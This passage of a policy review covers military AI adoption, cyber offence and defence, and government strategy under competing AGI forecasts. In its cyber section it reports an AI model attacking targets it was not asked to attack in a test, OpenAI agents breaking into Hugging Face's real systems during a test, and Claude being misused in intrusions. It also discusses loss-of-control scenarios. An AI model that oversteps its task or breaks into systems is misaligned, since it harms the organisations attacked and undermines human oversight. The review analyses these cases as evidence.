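Anthropic wanted to keep the right to stop the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Hegseth's strategy had called for models without such limits and for contracts that allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI developers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. In June President Trump signed a memorandum that requires the government to end contracts with companies that restrict what the Pentagon can do with their technology.

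This dispute was about who decides how the armed forces use AI, so the board that waives rules could not have settled it. American forces used Claude in their main targeting system during the war with Iran, and a quarrel with its developer could have made them lose a tool they relied on. Political disputes can end the use of a technology even when it works well and its users want to keep it.

But the dispute also shows how fast the department can act when its leaders make something a priority. Approving seven more suppliers made it less dependent on any one supplier. Kane and Chaudhry object that it added no staff to test the new suppliers' models and now selects companies partly for their willingness to accept fewer limits. They argue that this could slow adoption later, since soldiers avoid systems they don't trust. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter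 control of AI, but past accidents support the concern. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries, running largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

### What is autonomous in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia each produce millions of uncrewed vehicles a year. Most are small drones that a pilot steers through a camera, and their success usually depends on the pilot's skill. According to Steckler, all uncrewed systems in the war still need at least one human pilot, and many need a crew.

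AI mostly helps drones as they near their targets, when jamming often breaks the radio link to the pilot. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target and the drone keeps flying towards it if the link fails. Other software helps to recognise vehicles or navigate without GPS. Companies also advertise swarms of drones that coordinate with each other, but in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone-guidance company, called the state of swarming "overstated".

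A guidance module from The Fourth Law costs $300. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though their strikes were still imprecise. The cost of getting one drone to its target is

cost per arrival = cost of drone / share that arrive

Suppose drones cost $500 each and 15% arrive, so each arrival costs about $3,300. The module raises the price to $800 and the share that arrive to 75%, which cuts the cost per arrival to about $1,070. On these figures, the module pays for itself on any drone that costs more than $75, even though many of the drones that arrive will still miss.

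Horowitz's theory would predict fast adoption here, because the module is cheap and the pilot keeps the same job. The war also removed some of the usual resistance. Senior Ukrainian officers were at first sceptical of small piloted drones because they considered them low-tech, but changed their minds when the alternative was losing ground. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* (2023) describes Ukrainian volunteers who could get useful military AI software into service in weeks, while much better-funded American offices often struggled.

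Full autonomy is harder, because a small drone can't carry much computing power. The best image-recognition models that fit on such devices perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions. A drone would also have to tell a working tank from a wrecked one, or a soldier from a civilian, through smoke and among decoys. Many units have dealt with jamming more simply, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot control the whole flight without AI.

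Both sides have used the same line of Nvidia processors in their drones, and Russia buys the processors through grey-market dealers. So far this looks more like Horowitz's scenario, in which commercial technology helps weaker countries keep up, than Ding and Dafoe's. Ding and Dafoe would expect a stronger civilian industry to matter more as uses multiply. The United States has a weakness in that industry, because American companies, Steckler argues, couldn't mass-produce autonomous drones without Chinese components.

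He expects that a major war would remove most, but not all, of the obstacles to American adoption. Political will can shorten a review, but building factories and retraining an army would still take time. A forecast of military adoption therefore depends partly on how likely a major war is.

### People, data and procurement

American practitioners mostly blame institutions for slow adoption. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them open questions about what would help or hinder the armed forces' use of AI, they most often mentioned a lack of skilled people. Respondents wanted soldiers who understand what AI does badly as well as what it does well. One predicted that whichever force learns fastest will win, even if its AI is slightly worse.

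Many respondents thought data was a tighter technical limit than computing power or talent. Different units store information in systems that can't exchange it, and secrecy rules keep much of it apart. Steckler quotes the manager of an army AI project, who said in 2024 that the army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a navy official, who said the fleet captured only a tiny share of the data its warships' sensors produced. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon sometimes can't train AI on data from its own operations because it never secured the rights to that data from the contractor.

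Roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles mentioned slow procurement. Many respondents also blamed a culture in which a failed programme can hurt an officer's career. The exact ranking of obstacles means little because of how the survey found its respondents and because a language model helped sort their answers. But the same obstacles appear in Replicator and the Apache programme, which makes the survey's general findings more convincing.

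*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that many of the national security leaders OpenAI interviewed considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, compared the position of armed forces with respect to AI to that of a person who sits down to a feast with his jaw wired shut.

Hegseth's strategy addresses all of these problems on paper. An office that refuses to share data with the AI office must now justify its refusal within seven days, and the services may use special pay to attract engineers. But *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, reports that none of the recruitment programmes the strategy called for had been made public. A new engineer also needs a security clearance, which takes most of a year.

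### Why cyber may be different

Few of these obstacles apply to a criminal with a laptop, who can try a new model without new equipment, budget approval or a safety certificate. In Horowitz's terms, adoption costs little and requires almost no reorganisation. Military cyber units are less free because they have commanders and lawyers. Two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would also ban autonomous cyber operations.

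Attackers can tolerate unreliable tools as well. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Cyber attackers can use less reliable tools than hospitals can. An attacker with a 5% chance of getting into each of 30 organisations has a 79% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent, but a hospital could not use a diagnostic tool that was right only 5% of the time.

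AI's cyber abilities are improving quickly in tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Models completed half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. By May 2026 the newest models were ahead of the eight-month doubling trend.

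In September 2026, The Next Web reported another of the institute's results. In 29.2% of runs, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack through other organisations' software suppliers without being asked to attack those targets, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such results measure what a model can do under favourable conditions. The institute ran the Astra test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and the version OpenAI sells refuses advanced cyber requests. A simulated network may also lack the security staff who would notice an intruder and respond. A criminal using a commercial model faces both the safeguards and the security staff, though safeguards matter less for open-weight models.

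Attackers use AI in real operations. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The group succeeded in only a small number of cases, and Claude's output sometimes included false findings. Both accounts come from the company that makes Claude, are hard for outsiders to check, and cover only the attackers it caught.

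In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human attacker. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Because this was an accident, it isn't evidence of how fast attackers are adopting AI, but it does show that AI agents can break into real systems, not just simulated ones.

### Are defenders adopting AI as fast?

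Defenders can use the same technology, and they have some advantages. They can examine their own software before anyone attacks it, and AI developers have given selected organisations early access to their strongest cyber models. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them.

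But a repair protects only the organisations that install it. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, over the year, organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Many organisations delay because an update might interrupt a service people depend on. AI that finds more flaws could add to the backlog of repairs, at least until organisations trust AI to install them too.

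Government defenders face the same certification delays as the rest of government. If the length of tasks that attackers' models can handle doubles every eight months, it grows about threefold during a 12-month approval and almost fivefold during an 18-month one. The defender's tool might then enter service two or three generations behind the models available to attackers.

In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 73% of practitioners named cyber defence as one of the best opportunities for AI in the armed forces, but respondents expected attackers to benefit first. When asked about the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats in general, 59% named speed of response, the most common answer. Several said the hard part was getting defensive tools into use at scale.

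No survey compares what share of their work attackers and defenders do with AI, and attackers are unlikely to answer one. The gap between the two probably also varies with the organization being defended. A large cloud company can test and install a repair automatically across its network, while a small hospital may run old equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates.

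## What each forecast would have governments do

Governments have to set budgets, approve power lines and decide who may buy advanced chips before they know which forecast is right. Webster took each of his three camps in turn and worked out what the United States should do if that camp were correct.

| | Near-term view (sprinters) | Gradual-adoption view (marathoners) | Bubble view (skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|
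| Spending | Put general AI first, even if new fighters and submarines have to wait | Weigh AI against other priorities case by case | Pay for AI only where the benefit is beyond dispute, and buy ships and long-range weapons |
| Energy and data centres | Huge campuses for training models, with whatever power is available soonest | Smaller centres near users; solar, batteries and gas now, advanced reactors and a bigger grid later | Avoid building inefficient power plants for demand that may not come |
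| Chips | Hoard the best ones and keep them from China | Use more of them to run models and fewer to train them | Be wary of export controls, since China may waste money on AI without them |
| Talent | Immediate visas for elite researchers | More science education at home and recruitment from partners, perhaps especially India | Teach the public to deal with misinformation |
| Alliances | Strict joint embargoes, and lasting leverage from being first | A long-term network of AI partners, including India and countries in the Middle East | Avoid pressing allies to join chip controls |

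The near-term plan would require the most government action. Webster thinks Washington would also have to protect key people and sites, such as the Spruce Pine facility that produces ultra-pure quartz for chipmaking, because China might use violence to avoid coming second. The government could save money by having allies build some of the data centres, but Chinese companies might then get access to the chips inside them.

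Webster recommends the gradual plan for now because a government can scale it up or down as evidence arrives. He considers the bubble plan the riskiest because a government that followed it could do little except watch, and AI can change faster than officials notice. For example, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in less than two years.

His pairing of forecasts with policies is too simple, though. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom he counts as skeptics, don't propose buying ships instead of AI, and many people who expect general AI soon want to slow its development.

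### Resilience and wider use

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the forecast behind them is wrong. Their top priority is resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Many of their proposals would be useful however AI develops, including early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press.

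They also want governments to help people adopt AI, partly by paying for things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as worker training, public data and a reliable electricity grid. Regulation can help too. In 2000 an American law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

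Governments themselves can also adopt AI too fast. New York City, for example, launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But if agencies wait too long, people will take their tax and welfare questions to commercial chatbots that are accountable to nobody.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies or countries. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known. To keep AI scarce, governments would need ever stricter controls on what companies release and what researchers publish. A single flaw could also affect many services at once if they all depended on one approved model.

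Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recommends tracking them in much the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept export controls as a modest measure but doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers for more than a few months. Their argument is weakest if AI research accelerates, because a few months' delay matters more when AI is improving quickly.

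"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that one group of its proposals is a gamble. These proposals favour competition among developers, including through open models, which would spread defences widely if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so reversing the policy would not undo its effects.

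### Racing and slowing down

People who expect general AI soon disagree about policy mainly because they disagree about whether anyone could control it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a "dominance doctrine" with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters both expect rapid progress towards superintelligence. Supporters of the dominance doctrine think its makers could control it and want their own country to build it first, while supporters of the extinction doctrine think its makers would lose control and want nobody to build it.

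In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prevent anyone from developing general AI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Their report grew out of a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose a different response for each of five scenarios for 2030. If AI stalls near its current level, governments should promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences. If it becomes much more capable but falls short of general AI, they should manage the disruption and coordinate regulation. If two or more countries control superintelligent systems, governments should prioritise avoiding war, or preventing tyranny if only one country does. If nobody can control such systems, the only good response is to stop anyone from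 building them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota focused on extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them, so their selection doesn't indicate which outcomes are likely.

Many prominent researchers signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI experiments, but no pause followed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that their plan would probably need every government with jurisdiction over a leading AI company to take part. A smaller step would be to give one government the legal right to pause AI development. *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, favors this over state ownership.

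Security specialists are also uneasy about racing. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% of the practitioners surveyed put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept while still pushing for American leadership. These respondents don't necessarily support a pause, since they might prefer to make the race safer.

Even being sure that superintelligence is coming and controllable doesn't settle what a government should do. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman (2026) say policy also depends on whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough and whether China is really racing. If copying is hard and China is racing, they think Washington might have to consider a programme like the Manhattan Project, which secretly built the atomic bomb. If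 copying is easy and China isn't racing, they find the case for holding back somewhat stronger.

Many specialists at a 2025 forum in the US Capitol doubted that such a project could work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). The original depended on secrecy and government control, while private companies around the world develop AI largely in the open.

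### What each policy could lose

The next table shows the main loss from each of Webster's three plans in the world that each view expects. Stranded data centres are those with too little paying work.

| Policy | General AI arrives within a few years | AI spreads gradually | AI is a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out effort | Neglected conventional forces | Neglected conventional forces, and a rival that adopts AI faster | Stranded data centres |
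| Flexible effort | A lost technological lead, if the country can't speed up in time | Little beyond the cost of unused preparations | Some stranded data centres |
| Minimal effort | A lost technological lead, possibly for good | A technological lead lost slowly | Little beyond useful AI that arrives late |

The flexible effort is appealing because it avoids the worst loss in the second and third columns. It does badly only if general AI arrives soon, so the choice between it and an all-out effort depends on how likely that is.

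Let p be the probability that general AI arrives within a few years. Let G be how much less the country would lose with an all-out effort than with a flexible one if general AI does arrive, and let W be how much more it would lose if general AI doesn't. The all-out effort has the lower expected loss when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × W, so the break-even probability is

p* = W / (W + G)

The losses below are invented and use an arbitrary scale. For simplicity, the gradual and bubble worlds share a column.

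| | General AI arrives soon | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with an all-out effort | 20 | 50 |
| Loss with a flexible effort | 80 | 10 |

Here G = 80 − 20 = 60 and W = 50 − 10 = 40, so p* = 40 / 100 = 40%. The result depends heavily on the assumed losses. Each row below changes one of the four numbers.

| Assumption changed | G | W | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 40% |
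| The first country keeps its lead for good, so a flexible effort loses 380 | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| Rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, so a flexible effort loses only 30 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Companies bear most of the cost, so an unnecessary all-out effort loses only 25 | 60 | 15 | 20% |
| Racing leads to war or loss of control, so an all-out effort loses 100 if general AI arrives | −20 | 40 | None is high enough |

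People who agree on when general AI will arrive can therefore disagree completely about policy. Much depends on whether the first country to build it would gain a permanent lead, which would justify racing even if there were only a one-in-ten chance that general AI is near. Someone who fears losing control of AI can be certain that it is near and still oppose racing, because in the last row racing is the worse choice at every probability.

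The forecasts fall on both sides of 40%. Security practitioners put the chance of general AI by 2032 at 50%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about 20% by 2039 under a stricter definition. A government with the first set of losses might race if it trusted the practitioners and hold back if it trusted the panel.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI risks. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar cases, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, and experts' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, and it is sometimes unclear whether the policy would help or harm. These are good reasons not to use the formula to choose a policy, but it is still useful for finding out which assumption an argument depends on.

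The formula can also help governments decide whether to make plans at all. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of general AI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans. Suppose a set of plans costs 1 on the same scale and would reduce the loss by a net 30 if general AI arrived. The break-even probability is then 1/31, or about 3%. A 5% chance is therefore enough to justify planning, although it wouldn't justify an all-out effort in any row of the table.

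Chorev and Predd (2025) make a similar case from history in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each disrupted an American president's strategy. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly not planned for the hardest versions of them. Despite the title, Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt whether or not they expect much from AI.

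### Is waiting really flexible?

A flexible plan works only if a government can speed up in time. It may get little warning, since even security specialists disagree about whether reliable signs will appear before general AI does. If models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold in a year, and a newly hired engineer can wait about that long for a US security clearance. IAPS's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that the US government has several legal routes for bringing in outside experts during a crisis, but that hiring procedures, clearances and conflict-of-interest rules slow all of them.

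Energy projects take longer. Webster doesn't expect the United States to build many advanced reactors until the 2030s, so a government that wants power from them in 2035 has to start well before it knows whether it will need that power.

Weapons take the longest to enter service. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. Navies would then have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. This example also complicates the table of losses, because if general AI did arrive soon, some of the conventional forces that a cautious government had kept buying might be obsolete before they entered service.

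American companies, however, are already racing to develop AI, even if the federal government waits. When Webster wrote, the government was spending $3.3 billion a year on AI research and development, compared with $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. The government can limit its own spending and still have access to the chips and laboratories it would need for a faster effort. This private capacity would shrink in a crash, and most other countries have nothing on a similar scale. A country without large AI companies would find it much harder to catch up later.

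Preparations can also provoke the race they are meant to guard against. Webster suggests a government following the gradual plan could lay the groundwork for an enormous state-backed data centre. A Chinese analyst looking at satellite images might see little difference between that groundwork and the start of an all-out effort. Sullivan and Feldman expect China would probably begin racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first.

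Suppose an all-out American effort is worth 60 if China holds back and 10 if China races. If the effort leaves a 70% chance that China races, it is worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 on average. With the original W of 40, the break-even probability rises from 40% to about 62%.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* warns that Chinese leaders might go beyond racing and attempt a limited attack on an American project if they thought it would soon leave them defenceless. The project would be hard to hide, because rivals could monitor its electricity use and notice where leading researchers had gone.

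But restraint doesn't guarantee that a rival will hold back. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that China could race in secret, and a government that had slowed down might find out too late. They recommend choosing the most likely future as a base case, then asking whether each policy would also work in other futures, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much damage it would do if the base case were wrong. Lifting an export ban, which a government can do in a day, is easier than rebuilding a team of submarine designers who have found other jobs.

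### What all three views can support

Some measures make sense under every forecast, though for different reasons. Independent testing of AI models is probably the clearest case. Someone who expects general AI soon wants to know whether models can automate research and whether people can still control them. A supporter of gradual adoption would want trustworthy tests to help hospitals and ministries decide which systems to use. Someone who thinks AI is a bubble should want tests too, because they would stop the government from buying products that don't work.

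CNAS (2025) recommends adequate funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI. The Pentagon, by contrast, has halved the staff of its own testing office.

Cyber defence also has broad support. On the near-term view, the government has to stop rivals from stealing a leading model's weights. On the gradual view, attackers can use new AI long before most organisations have adapted to it. If the bubble bursts, criminals will still have the models they downloaded, and old software will still need repairs.

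Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which can't afford it themselves. They find some encouragement in the history of automated tools that search software for flaws. These tools caused pain at first, when teenagers could bring down major websites. But although the tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, they mostly help defenders, who know their own systems better than intruders do.

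A government that screens orders for synthetic DNA also makes a biological attack harder, whether the attacker got help from a superintelligence, an ordinary chatbot or a textbook. In *After Mythos* (2026), Rosen and Covino likewise urge the White House to prepare for more than the cyber risks that led Anthropic to restrict one model.

Contingency plans cost little enough that most skeptics can accept them, and the same officials could plan for a market crash. RAND already runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes secure channels for companies to report dangerous incidents, and a central office to bring together what different agencies know. The Future of Life Institute helped fund both the Federation's report and IST's survey, but someone could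 support these proposals without believing that general AI is near.

Webster adds skilled workers, strong universities and more electricity to the list. If AI companies fail, engineers can work elsewhere and a stronger grid can supply homes and factories. A power station built for one remote data centre would be harder to reuse, so people who agree on the need for more electricity may still disagree about where to generate it.

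Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive strategy, which may make them more appealing to officials who care mainly about beating China. People on both sides of the debate supported transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no concrete federal measures on any of the three by May 2026. They blame the way American government works, because resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order.

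The agreement would also weaken once a test found something alarming. CNAS wants the government to plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. People who fear losing control of AI would let officials block a dangerous model. Kapoor and Narayanan would demand much stronger justification for blocking a model, since it restricts a company before anyone has done harm. They would rather use the warning to repair the systems an attacker might target.
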